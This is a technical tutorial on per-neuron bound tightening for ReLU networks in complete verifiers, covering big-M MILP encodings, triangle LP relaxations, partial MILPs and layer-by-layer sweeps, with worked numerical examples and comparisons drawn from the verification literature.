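# Tightening ReLU neuron bounds with one LP or MILP per neuron in complete neural network verifiers

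## What is a neuron bound, and why does a complete verifier need it?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover it. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the set on which the network misbehaves. Each neuron has a lower and an upper bound, which are numbers that its value cannot go below or above for any input in the set. A complete verifier searches through cases, and starting with good neuron bounds leaves it fewer cases to search.

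Fast methods compute rough bounds for a whole network in a few passes through its layers. A slower method, per-neuron tightening, solves two optimization problems for each neuron, one to minimize its value and one to maximize it. This is known in the optimization literature as optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT). It is useful in practice only if it saves the verifier more search time than it takes to run.

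### Networks and verification queries

A ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Call the input vector a₀. Layer i forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that replaces negative numbers by zero:

zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

The matrix Wᵢ and the vector bᵢ hold the trained weights and biases. Each entry of zᵢ is one neuron's pre-activation value, and the matching entry of aᵢ is its post-activation value. The last layer usually outputs the weighted sum without applying a ReLU. A ReLU is active when its pre-activation value is positive, which it outputs unchanged, and inactive when that value is negative, in which case it outputs zero. Both cases give zero when the value is exactly zero. A neuron's pre-activation bounds are numbers l and u such that its pre-activation value z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for every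 input under consideration.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) define a verification query as a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some allowed input produces an unsafe output, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT), which is the answer an engineer hopes for, if none does.

The standard example is local robustness, where the allowed inputs are those whose coordinates each differ from those of a given input x₀ by at most δ. The unsafe outputs are those that rank a different class first, so an UNSAT answer means that no perturbation within this limit can change the network's decision about x₀. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, generated 3,000 such queries for one network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They drew 1,000 inputs at random and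 tried each with δ set to 0.08, 0.09 and 0.1. This network's decision is an advisory to the aircraft, such as a weak left turn.

### Case splits and the search tree

The weighted sums in a network are linear, and computers handle large systems of linear constraints well. The ReLUs are harder to handle because they are not linear. A complete verifier deals with them by case splits, replacing a query with two new ones, one in which a chosen ReLU is active and one in which it is inactive. In each new query, that ReLU is a linear function.

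In a small example network from Swisa and Katz, the inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Two neurons have pre-activation values p = 2x₁ and q = x₁ − x₂, and the output is −max(0, p) + max(0, q). The verifier must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. Simple arithmetic gives the bounds −2 ≤ p ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ q ≤ 1. Both ReLUs are unstable because each range includes negative and positive values, so the bounds don't determine whether either ReLU is active. If a neuron's lower bound were at least 0, or its upper bound at most 0, its ReLU would be fixed and the verifier would have no reason to split on it.

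Suppose the verifier splits on p first. In the inactive half, x₁ is at most 0, and because x₂ is never negative, the upper bound on q drops from 1 to 0, which makes q inactive too. The output is therefore 0 throughout this half and cannot reach −0.5, so the verifier closes the case without splitting on q. The other half contains the point (0.3, 0.7), where the output is −0.6, so the query is SAT. Splitting on q first would also save a split, because where q is active, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, and p must be active too. Swisa and Katz, who use the example to show that the order of splits matters, overlook this and treat p as undecided in both halves.

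Repeated splitting produces a search tree, with the original query at the root and increasingly constrained subqueries below it. Fixing the phase of every unstable ReLU reduces the network to a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to check, but n unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive phases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm to avoid exponential growth on every query.

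An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Real search trees are far smaller. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, proved one safety property on 41 of these networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or about 37,000 per network. Neuron bounds account for a good part of the difference. Reluplex recomputed them as it searched, and after it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

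Bounds that a verifier computes at the root, before any split, can also shrink the search. If they fix k ReLUs, the worst case falls from 2ⁿ combinations to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so fixing 20 more ReLUs cuts it by a factor of about a million. The reduction in an actual run is harder to estimate, because the verifier might have closed most of those branches early anyway.

### The solvers behind the search

A verifier based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a logical search engine, which decides which ReLUs to assume active or inactive, with a solver that checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a common solution. If they don't, the search engine withdraws one or more assumptions and tries another case. Reluplex and its successor Marabou both work this way.

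Branch and bound is much the same search, described in the language of optimization. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) divides it into a bounding method and a branching method. The bounding method works on a safety margin, which is positive when the output is safe. If it shows that the margin stays above zero on a subquery, the verifier closes that subquery. If it finds an input with a negative margin, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the branching method splits the subquery further. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) described earlier verifiers, from both optimization and SMT, as instances of branch and bound.

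A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear expression of real-valued variables under linear constraints. Solvers routinely handle LPs with many thousands of variables. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also restricts some variables to whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent whether a ReLU is inactive or active, so a MILP can describe a ReLU network exactly. However, solving it may again take exponential time.

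Verification researchers widely use Gurobi, a commercial solver for LPs and MILPs. A 2017 experiment shows how much case splits matter. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple ACAS Xu queries with a limit of four hours each. It solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, only the three it solved needed no case split. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) added a mode that passes the whole query to Gurobi, on the grounds that Gurobi and Marabou's own search can have complementary strengths.

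### Interval propagation and its weakness

The simplest way to bound neurons is interval propagation, which computes each neuron's bounds from the previous layer's bounds alone. For the lower bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of the neuron it comes from and each negative weight by the upper bound, then adds the products and the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the lower and upper bounds in this calculation. To pass a ReLU, it replaces negative bounds with zero. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), bounding every neuron this way takes about as much computation as running the network four times.

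Interval propagation gives exact bounds in the first layer if each input varies independently within its own range. From the second layer on, the bounds are usually loose, because neurons in the same layer depend on the same inputs but interval propagation treats them as independent. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give the example of a network that computes 2x and −x and adds them. For x between 0 and 1, the sum also lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1 and 2.

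Their larger example has inputs x from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval propagation bounds the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so it bounds the output between 0 and 22. An output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. The true range is 6 to 16. If the safety property requires the output to stay below 20, the network satisfies it, but interval propagation cannot prove it.

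These errors compound. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) calculated how fast they grow in a network without ReLUs, where each layer only applies a random rotation or reflection. With n neurons per layer, interval bounds widen by a factor of about √(2n/π) at every layer, while the exact bounds widen by that factor only at the first. For a width of 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers an input range of ±1 becomes roughly ±32,000 under interval bounds, when the exact range is about ±8.

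*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the exact ranges in a purely linear network come from multiplying all the weight matrices together and then taking absolute values. Interval propagation takes absolute values in each matrix before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions that would have cancelled add up instead. For random initial weights, the paper proves that the ratio of exact to interval width shrinks exponentially with depth, and its measurements on ReLU networks at initialization show the same trend.

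How tight the intervals are can depend on how the network was trained. Mao and colleagues measured the ratio for very small input boxes on a four-layer network that classifies small photographs. After ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network with deliberately perturbed images, the ratio was 0.001, so the intervals were about a thousand times too wide. Training that optimizes the interval bounds raised the ratio to 0.80 but lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0%. A verifier that must handle networks regardless of how they were trained cannot rely on interval propagation to fix many ReLUs in the deeper layers.

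### The cheap standard, and the costlier alternative

Symbolic bound propagation avoids much of this loss without calling an LP solver. It carries linear expressions through the network instead of plain numbers. In the example with x and y, Wang and colleagues keep 2x + 3y and x + y, subtract them to get x + 2y, and only then insert the input ranges, which gives the exact bounds 6 and 16. An unstable ReLU can't be written as a single linear expression. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which encloses such a ReLU between two lines. The usual upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at both ends of its range; the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has bounded the neuron by linear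 functions of the input, whose extreme values follow from a formula. This takes more computation than interval propagation, and the amount grows with the number of inputs, but it is still modest. In 2018 CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core to certify a network with over 10,000 neurons. Marabou runs this kind of analysis, under the names DeepPoly and CROWN, by default at every new state of its search, so a slower method has to improve on these bounds to be useful.

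The bounds from this two-line relaxation can be tightened, because the lines enclose more than the ReLU itself. The wider the range from l to u, the more extra area they enclose, so loose bounds in an early layer loosen the bounds in every later one. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) formulates per-neuron tightening as one maximization and one minimization for each neuron, under constraints that describe all the layers before it. Solving each problem exactly as a MILP gives the tightest possible bound but is NP-hard, like verification itself. An LP approximation is much faster but gives a weaker bound.

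Either way, a single pass over an ACAS Xu network requires solving 600 problems. A network with 10,000 neurons requires 20,000. Even at a tenth of a second each, those would take one processor core more than half an hour, before the verifier has made its first split.

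## How does an LP or a MILP compute the bound of one neuron?

One program maximizes the neuron's pre-activation value and another minimizes it, under the same constraints. These constraints describe the part of the network that feeds the neuron: the inputs, the weighted sums in the earlier layers, and the ReLUs between them. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) write out this program for a general network in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*.

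A very small network is enough to show each step. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons. In this example a₁ and a₂ are the values before the ReLUs, and r₁ and r₂ are the values after them. A neuron b in the next layer combines r₁ and r₂. Its upper bound is the solution of this program:

maximize b = 2r₁ + r₂ − 4.5

subject to −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂,

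r₁ = max(0, a₁) and r₂ = max(0, a₂).

Interval propagation bounds both a₁ and a₂ between −2 and 2. These bounds are exact, and they leave both ReLUs unstable. In the next layer, interval propagation treats r₁ and r₂ as independent, each ranging from 0 to 2, so it bounds b between −4.5 and 1.5. But b cannot reach 1.5, because r₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and r₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

Only the last line of the program is nonlinear. How the solver handles that line determines whether the program is an LP or a MILP and how tight the bound on b is.

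### Describing a ReLU exactly

Let z be the pre-activation value of some earlier neuron, r the output of its ReLU, and l and u the bounds already known for z. For a fixed ReLU the program needs only r = z if it is active, or r = 0 if it is inactive. An unstable one, with l < 0 < u, needs a binary variable d, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. Four linear constraints then describe it exactly:

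r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u·d

r ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 0, the third constraint becomes r ≤ 0, which together with r ≥ 0 gives r = 0. The second constraint then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes r ≤ z − l, which holds because r = 0 and z ≥ l. If d = 1, the fourth constraint becomes r ≤ z, which together with the second gives r = z. The first constraint then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes r ≤ u, which holds because z ≤ u. At z = 0, d can take either value, and both give r = 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove the equivalence this way in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

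Optimizers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that traditionally stands where l and u stand here. M must be large enough to switch a constraint off when it should not apply. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) used the same "sufficiently large" M for every ReLU in the network. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) computed a separate M for each neuron by interval arithmetic and left out the binary variable wherever the intervals fixed the ReLU. According to Tjeng and colleagues, *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) described the only earlier MILP verifier that used separate values for l and u.

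The encoding is exact for any valid M, but the choice of M affects how well a MILP solver can bound the neuron before branching. The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, solves the resulting LP, and branches only where that LP doesn't settle the answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that a large M makes this LP weak. In the example, if the encoding uses M = 100 for both ReLUs, in place of u and −l, the exact upper bound on b doesn't change, but the LP's upper bound is 147.5. This is far worse than the 1.5 that interval arithmetic gives with almost no computation.

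Even a moderate M can make verification much slower. Tjeng and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs and replaced each neuron's l and u with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, most of it spent computing the neuron bounds. The average number of nodes in the solver's search tree rose from about 2 to about 1,280.

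### Relaxing the binary variable gives the triangle

For an LP, d has to become an ordinary variable between 0 and 1. What this allows can be written without d. Multiply the constraint r ≤ u·d by −l, which is positive, and multiply r ≤ z − l·(1 − d) by u. When the two are added, the terms in d cancel, and what remains is

(u − l)·r ≤ u·(z − l), or r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Every point that the relaxed encoding allows therefore satisfies r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and this third inequality. Conversely, if a point (z, r) satisfies all three, then z lies between l and u, so d = (z − l)/(u − l) lies between 0 and 1. With this d, both u·d and z − l·(1 − d) equal u(z − l)/(u − l), so both of the original constraints hold. The relaxed big-M encoding and the three inequalities thus allow exactly the same pairs of z and r.

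With z on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The triangle's upper edge is the line that CROWN uses. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, call the equivalence a folklore result and prove it by finding the value of d that gives r the widest range.

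*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the triangle to neural network verification by writing its three inequalities directly, without a binary variable. Ehlers used them in Planet, a verifier that combines a SAT solver with an LP solver, and many later papers call the triangle the Planet relaxation. He also described how to tighten each neuron's bounds with the triangle by computing initial bounds with interval arithmetic, building the LP for the whole network, minimizing and maximizing every node, and rebuilding the LP with the new bounds.

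### Three upper bounds for the same neuron

In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the triangle's upper edge gives r₁ ≤ 1 + a₁/2 and r₂ ≤ 1 + a₂/2. Both outputs have positive weights in b, so an LP solver pushes them up to these limits:

b ≤ 2(1 + a₁/2) + (1 + a₂/2) − 4.5 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.5

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it is 0.5. At that point a₁ = 2 and r₁ = 2, which matches the real network. The whole gap between the LP's answer and the true one comes from r₂, which the triangle allows to be 1 even though a₂ = 0 and the true output is 0.

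The full MILP has two binary variables and so four cases. If both ReLUs are active, the sum 2r₁ + r₂ is 3x₁ + x₂, which is at most 4. If only the first is active, the sum is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is also at most 4. If only the second is active, the sum is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. The largest value is 4, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so b is at most −0.5.

A partial MILP is a compromise in which some unstable ReLUs keep their binary variables and the rest are relaxed to triangles. Liao and colleagues call the ReLUs with binary variables opened. In this network the choice of which one to open decides everything:

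| Treatment of the two ReLUs | Lower bound on b | Upper bound on b | What the bounds say about b's ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −4.5 | 1.5 | unstable |
| LP, both relaxed | −4.5 | 0.5 | unstable |
| Partial MILP, only r₁ opened | −4.5 | 0.5 | unstable |
| Partial MILP, only r₂ opened | −4.5 | −0.5 | inactive |
| Full MILP | −4.5 | −0.5 | inactive |

Opening r₁ does not improve the bound because the LP's solution already had the correct value for r₁. Opening only r₂ gives the exact bound with half the binary variables.

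The lower bound is the same in every row. Neither output can be negative, so b is at least −4.5, and the network reaches this value at x₁ = x₂ = −1. More generally, the two lower edges of the triangle are the ReLU itself, and only the upper edge differs from it, so the LP gives the correct value when the objective pushes a ReLU's output down. Liao and colleagues use this fact for neurons in the layer just before the target. If such a neuron has a negative weight, opening it cannot lower the target's upper bound. The rule is less simple in deeper networks, where a neuron influences the target along several paths with different signs.

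### Why each result is a valid bound

For any allowed input, the network's values of z and r satisfy all the constraints of the full MILP, with d = 1 for each active ReLU and d = 0 for each inactive one. They therefore also satisfy the constraints of every relaxed version. This means the solver optimizes over a set that contains every combination of values the network can produce, and possibly some that it can't. The maximum it finds is therefore at least the neuron's true maximum, and the minimum it finds is at most the true minimum.

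The argument relies on the earlier bounds being correct. If a neuron's true maximum were 3 but the program used u = 2, the constraint r ≤ u·d would exclude values the neuron can take, and the bounds computed for later neurons could be wrong. Working forward from the input layer avoids this, because interval arithmetic gives correct bounds for the first layer and each later program uses only bounds already known to be correct.

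Each method's upper bound is a maximum over the set of points it allows, so allowing more points can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged. The full MILP allows only points that the network can produce. A partial MILP replaces the exact description of some ReLUs with their triangles, which adds points and removes none. The LP relaxes every ReLU, so it allows everything that any partial MILP allows. Interval arithmetic allows still more, because it ignores every connection between the outputs of the previous layer. The upper bounds therefore stay equal or get worse in the order full MILP, partial MILP, LP and interval arithmetic, provided that all four methods start from the same bounds on the earlier neurons and that the programs include those bounds as constraints.

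*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that many of the fast symbolic bound propagation methods amount to solving the triangle LP after dropping some of its inequalities, which makes the answer quick to compute. The LP is therefore at least as tight as these methods when they use the same earlier bounds, but it is not always tighter. In the example, CROWN's upper bound on b is also 0.5, because only the two upper edges matter there and CROWN keeps both. If a verifier already runs CROWN, solving this LP would not improve the bound, but solving the MILP would.

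The condition about equal earlier bounds matters in practice because a partial MILP that starts from loose bounds has larger triangle relaxations and can give a looser bound than an LP that starts from tight ones.

Solving a partial MILP with K opened ReLUs takes at most 2ᴷ LPs, as Liao and colleagues note, and solvers such as Gurobi usually need far fewer. Choosing the K ReLUs is a separate problem.

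### What a tighter bound gains

Once the MILP has shown that b is at most −0.5, b's ReLU is fixed at zero. The verifier never has to split on it, and the programs for later neurons need neither a binary variable nor a triangle for it.

The number of ReLUs that remain unstable indicates the difficulty of a query better than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds by interval arithmetic, and then by LP where that was not enough. In their digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, about 121 remained unstable for an average image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. A second network with the same architecture, trained by a different method, had about 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds. A network ten times larger, with 48,064 ReLUs, had only about 312 unstable ones and took 46 seconds. The count of unstable ReLUs isn't the only cause of these differences, because in the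 faster networks the bounds also ruled out more of the ten digits as possible answers before the search began.

A tighter bound can help even when it doesn't fix a ReLU as active or inactive, because l and u are also the coefficients of the big-M encoding and determine the size of the triangle. At z = 0 a ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to −lu/(u − l). For b, this limit is 1.125 with the interval bounds and 0.45 with the LP bounds.

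Tighter bounds on b also help in the next layer. Suppose the output of b's ReLU has a positive weight in some later neuron, and the LP for that neuron relaxes all the earlier ReLUs. The constraints on r₁ and r₂ keep b itself at or below 0.5. If the triangle for b uses the interval bounds −4.5 and 1.5, the output of b's ReLU can still reach 1.25. With the LP bounds −4.5 and 0.5, it can reach only 0.5. With the MILP bounds it is 0, the correct value. The LPs for the later neuron differ only in the values of l and u for b.

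Plate and colleagues measured both effects on 1,080 small networks trained to imitate three mathematical test functions of two variables. Tightening by LP reduced the average distance between l and u to about 54% of its value under interval arithmetic and raised the share of fixed ReLUs by 5.5 percentage points. They then had Gurobi minimize each network's output. On the networks where Gurobi found the optimum with both sets of bounds, the tighter bounds cut its running time to about 57%, but they did not help it solve many more problems within the five-minute limit. In one network with ten hidden layers, the coefficients in the last layer fell by a factor of roughly 100, although they still grew exponentially from layer to layer. Because these were optimization problems with only two inputs, the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in verifying image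 classifiers.

### Adding the property to the program

Ehlers also included in his LPs the property that the verifier is trying to refute. The resulting bounds hold only for inputs that could be counterexamples, so they can be much tighter.

In the example, suppose b is the network's output and any value of 0 or more is unsafe. Adding b ≥ 0 to the LP and combining it with the upper edges of the two triangles gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3. Within the allowed inputs, this means a₁ is at least 1 and a₂ lies between −1/3 and 1. The first ReLU is now fixed as active, so r₁ = a₁, and the second has a much smaller triangle, whose upper edge is r₂ ≤ 0.75a₂ + 0.25. With these constraints, b is at most 2.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 4.25, which never exceeds −0.25. That contradicts b ≥ 0, so the query is UNSAT. The proof takes two rounds of LPs and no binary variables, whereas a single LP without the property could not decide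 the query.

Without the property, repeating the LPs would have changed nothing, since the bounds on a₁ and a₂ were already exact. Including the property gives tighter bounds, but they are valid only for that query. Without the property, a₁ can be as low as −2, so a verifier that reused a₁ ≥ 1 for a different property could reach a false conclusion.

### What the triangle loses

The upper bound of 0.5 on b is the LP's exact optimum, so solving the LP more accurately would not improve it. The error comes from the constraints.

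The error arises at the point a₂ = 0, r₂ = 1. This point lies in the triangle because it is halfway between two points that the network can produce, a₂ = −2 with r₂ = 0 and a₂ = 2 with r₂ = 2. The first requires the input x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, and the second requires x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. Both inputs give a₁ = 0 and so r₁ = 0. But the LP combines the halfway point with r₁ = 2, which requires x₁ = x₂ = 1. Each ReLU's value is acceptable on its own, but no input, and no average of inputs, produces both.

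The triangle LP's bound is loose because the LP encloses each ReLU in its own region, and so loses information about which values can occur together. Linear constraints would give the exact bound of −0.5 if they described the smallest convex region containing every possible combination of x₁, x₂, r₁ and r₂, because a linear objective reaches its maximum over that region at a point the network can produce. But describing this region for a whole network is as hard as verifying the network.

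Salman and colleagues (2019) generalized this observation in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They put almost all the existing verifiers that relax a network layer by layer into one framework, and showed that none of them can do better than the framework's tightest relaxation, a limit they called a convex relaxation barrier. For ReLU networks, the tightest relaxation is an LP with the triangle at every unstable ReLU.

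The barrier is a property of the triangle, and there are tighter ways to relax a ReLU. The triangle treats r₂ as a function of the single number a₂. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues treat it as a function of all the values that enter the weighted sum, here x₁ and x₂, and derive the smallest convex region for that function when each of these values has its own range. One of the inequalities they obtain for the example is r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. It is easy to check, since x₁ is at most 1 and 1 − x₂ is never negative. Adding it to the LP gives

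2r₁ + r₂ ≤ (2 + x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 3 + x₁ ≤ 4

and the upper bound on b drops to the exact value of −0.5. The LP had the input x₂ = 1 among its variables all along, but the triangle for r₂ made no use of it. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so a program can't list them all. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a method that finds the one most violated by a proposed solution, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so that a solver can add them as it needs them.

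Their relaxation still handles one neuron at a time, and it assumes that the values entering a neuron vary independently within their ranges, which is not true in the deeper layers. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove points from the LP but keep every point the network can produce. These constraints can link neurons in any layers and can include the relaxed binary variables, which the triangle formulation has eliminated. A MILP solver normally generates such cutting planes itself, so even without branching on a binary variable, it can sometimes prove a bound that the triangle LP misses.

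## In what order are the neurons bounded, and how much of the network goes into each program?

The constraints for an unstable ReLU contain its bounds l and u as coefficients, so a verifier should bound a neuron's predecessors before it sets up the neuron's own program. The natural order is therefore from the input layer to the output layer. Each program can describe all the layers between the input and the neuron or only the last few before it, and sometimes it should also include layers after the neuron.

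### The sweep from input to output

In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo go through the layers in order. Their encoding splits each neuron's pre-activation value into a positive part and a negative part, at least one of which is zero. For each neuron, they delete from the MILP everything that belongs to later layers or to other neurons in the same layer, then solve the remaining program twice, once to maximize the positive part and once to maximize the negative part. The two maxima serve as u and −l in the programs for the next layer.

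The sweep can usually skip the first hidden layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact. In a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the sweep solves up to 200 programs in each of the other four layers. A program for layer 2 contains at most 100 unstable ReLUs, while one for layer 5 may contain 400.

Programs for the same layer use only the bounds of earlier layers, so they can all run at the same time. Fischetti and Jo point out that a cluster of computers can divide up a layer's programs and solve them without communicating. Liao and colleagues use the same scheme for partial MILPs. But the next layer has to wait for the new bounds. Even with a processor for every program, each layer takes as long as its slowest program, and the sweep takes the sum of these times. Extra processors therefore help more with wide networks than with deep ones, and a single hard neuron can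 delay all later layers.

Within a layer, Plate and colleagues use an arbitrary fixed order, citing a comparison by Rössig and Petkovic (2021) that found no advantage in more elaborate orderings. With LPs, the order doesn't matter because a bound from one neuron's LP can't tighten the LP of another neuron in the same layer. Suppose an LP has shown that neuron p is at most 3, and the verifier adds this limit to the LP for neuron q. Both LPs have the same constraints, and every point that satisfies them already has p ≤ 3, so the new limit excludes no points. A bound on p from a MILP could exclude some, but q's LP would then have to be solved after p's MILP.

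Solvers also compute their own bounds, but these can be much looser. Fischetti and Jo used CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, to look for the smallest change to an image that makes a small digit classifier give a chosen wrong answer. For a network with 54 ReLUs in five hidden layers, CPLEX solved 24% of the instances within 300 seconds using its own bounds, and 98% after a separate sweep had tightened them.

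They ran this sweep only once per network and saved the results, because the bounds held for any image. Bounds for a small neighbourhood of one image are tighter but have to be recomputed for each image. In a test by Tjeng and colleagues, the average time per image was 3.5 seconds with recomputed bounds and 58 seconds with reusable ones.

### Trying the cheapest method first

Many ReLUs turn out to be fixed after a little arithmetic, and an LP or MILP for such a neuron is wasted. Tjeng and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. It takes a list of bounding methods, sorted from cheapest to most expensive, and treats each neuron as follows:

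1. Set l to −∞ and u to +∞.
2. Compute an upper bound with the first method on the list, and keep it as u if it is smaller than the current u. If u is now 0 or less, stop, because the ReLU is inactive.
3. Compute a lower bound with the same method, and keep it as l if it is larger than the current l. If l is now 0 or more, stop, because the ReLU is active.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next method. If none is left, return l and u and treat the ReLU as unstable.

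The list of methods can consist of interval arithmetic, the LP and the full MILP. Tjeng and colleagues describe all three but used only the first two in their experiments. They also suggest adding methods that take more computation than interval arithmetic but less than the LP. A verifier that already runs CROWN has bounds from such a method.

For neuron b from the earlier example, interval arithmetic and the two LPs leave the ReLU unstable. The MILP for the upper bound then returns −0.5, so the procedure stops without running the MILP for the lower bound.

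Stopping early doesn't weaken the constraint for a fixed ReLU itself, because that constraint doesn't contain l or u. When Tjeng and colleagues skipped the interval step and used LPs from the start, computing the bounds took 7.7 seconds per image instead of 3.4, but the average size of the search tree stayed the same.

If the procedure stops with a loose upper bound on an active ReLU, the bounds in later layers can be slightly looser. The ReLU passes its value to the next layer, so that layer's interval bounds will be loose too. A program that includes the earlier layers is affected much less, because it contains the weighted sum that produces the value.

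Testing the upper bound first suits networks in which most fixed ReLUs are inactive. Whether most are inactive depends on training as well as architecture. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks that classify digits, each with 4,804 ReLUs. The one that was faster to verify had about twice as many inactive ReLUs as active ones, while the slower one had almost four times as many active as inactive.

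### Why later layers usually add nothing

Including later layers in a neuron's program makes it slower to solve without tightening the neuron's bounds. Suppose the program for a neuron in layer 3 also describes layers 4 and 5. Any point that satisfies the constraints up to layer 3 can be extended to satisfy the longer program by computing the weighted sums of layer 4, applying the ReLUs, setting each binary variable to match, and then doing the same for layer 5. This doesn't change the value of the neuron in layer 3, so the longer program allows every value that the shorter one does, and the two have the same optimum.

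Fischetti and Jo make the same observation about the exact MILP, starting from the input. Any input within its limits extends to a feasible solution, which is unique except for the binary variable of any ReLU whose pre-activation is exactly zero. Any such input also extends to a feasible solution of the LP, because the true output of a ReLU always lies in its triangle.

It does require that the bounds on the later neurons contain the values computed for them. Interval bounds always do, since they cover every combination of values within the earlier layers' bounds. Exact bounds from a previous sweep might not, because the LP allows some points that the network cannot produce, and such a point could push a later neuron past its true maximum. The later layer would then exclude that point, so a second sweep could improve some LP bounds slightly even without any new constraint.

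The argument fails when the program restricts the values that later layers can take. If the program requires the output to be unsafe, a point in layer 3 that leads to a safe output has no valid extension. In the earlier example, requiring b ≥ 0 raised the lower bound on a₁ from −2 to 1. *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) develops tightening procedures that use output bounds in this way for networks embedded in larger optimization problems.

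A case split on a later ReLU has the same effect. Fischetti and Jo note that a MILP with arbitrarily fixed binary variables, unlike one with a fixed input, may have no solution. Suppose the same two hidden neurons as before, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, feed a neuron c = 2r₁ + r₂ − 3 in the next layer. The true range of c is −3 to 1, so its ReLU is unstable. With no restriction on c, the lower bound on a₁ is −2.

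Suppose the search now splits on c and takes the active case, where 2r₁ + r₂ must be at least 3. The upper edges of the two triangles are r₁ ≤ 1 + a₁/2 and r₂ ≤ 1 + a₂/2, and together with the new condition they give

3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

Minimizing a₁ under this constraint gives −2/3, at x₁ = 1/3 and x₂ = −1. Minimizing a₂ gives −4/3. With these bounds the triangles shrink, and a second round of LPs has the constraint

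2.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ ≥ 1.2.

The LP minimum of a₁ is now 0, so its ReLU is fixed as active. A MILP would have given the exact minimum, 1, in one step. In the inactive case, where 2r₁ + r₂ is at most 3, the LP lowers the upper bound on a₁ from 2 to 1.5. This does not fix the ReLU, but it makes its triangle smaller.

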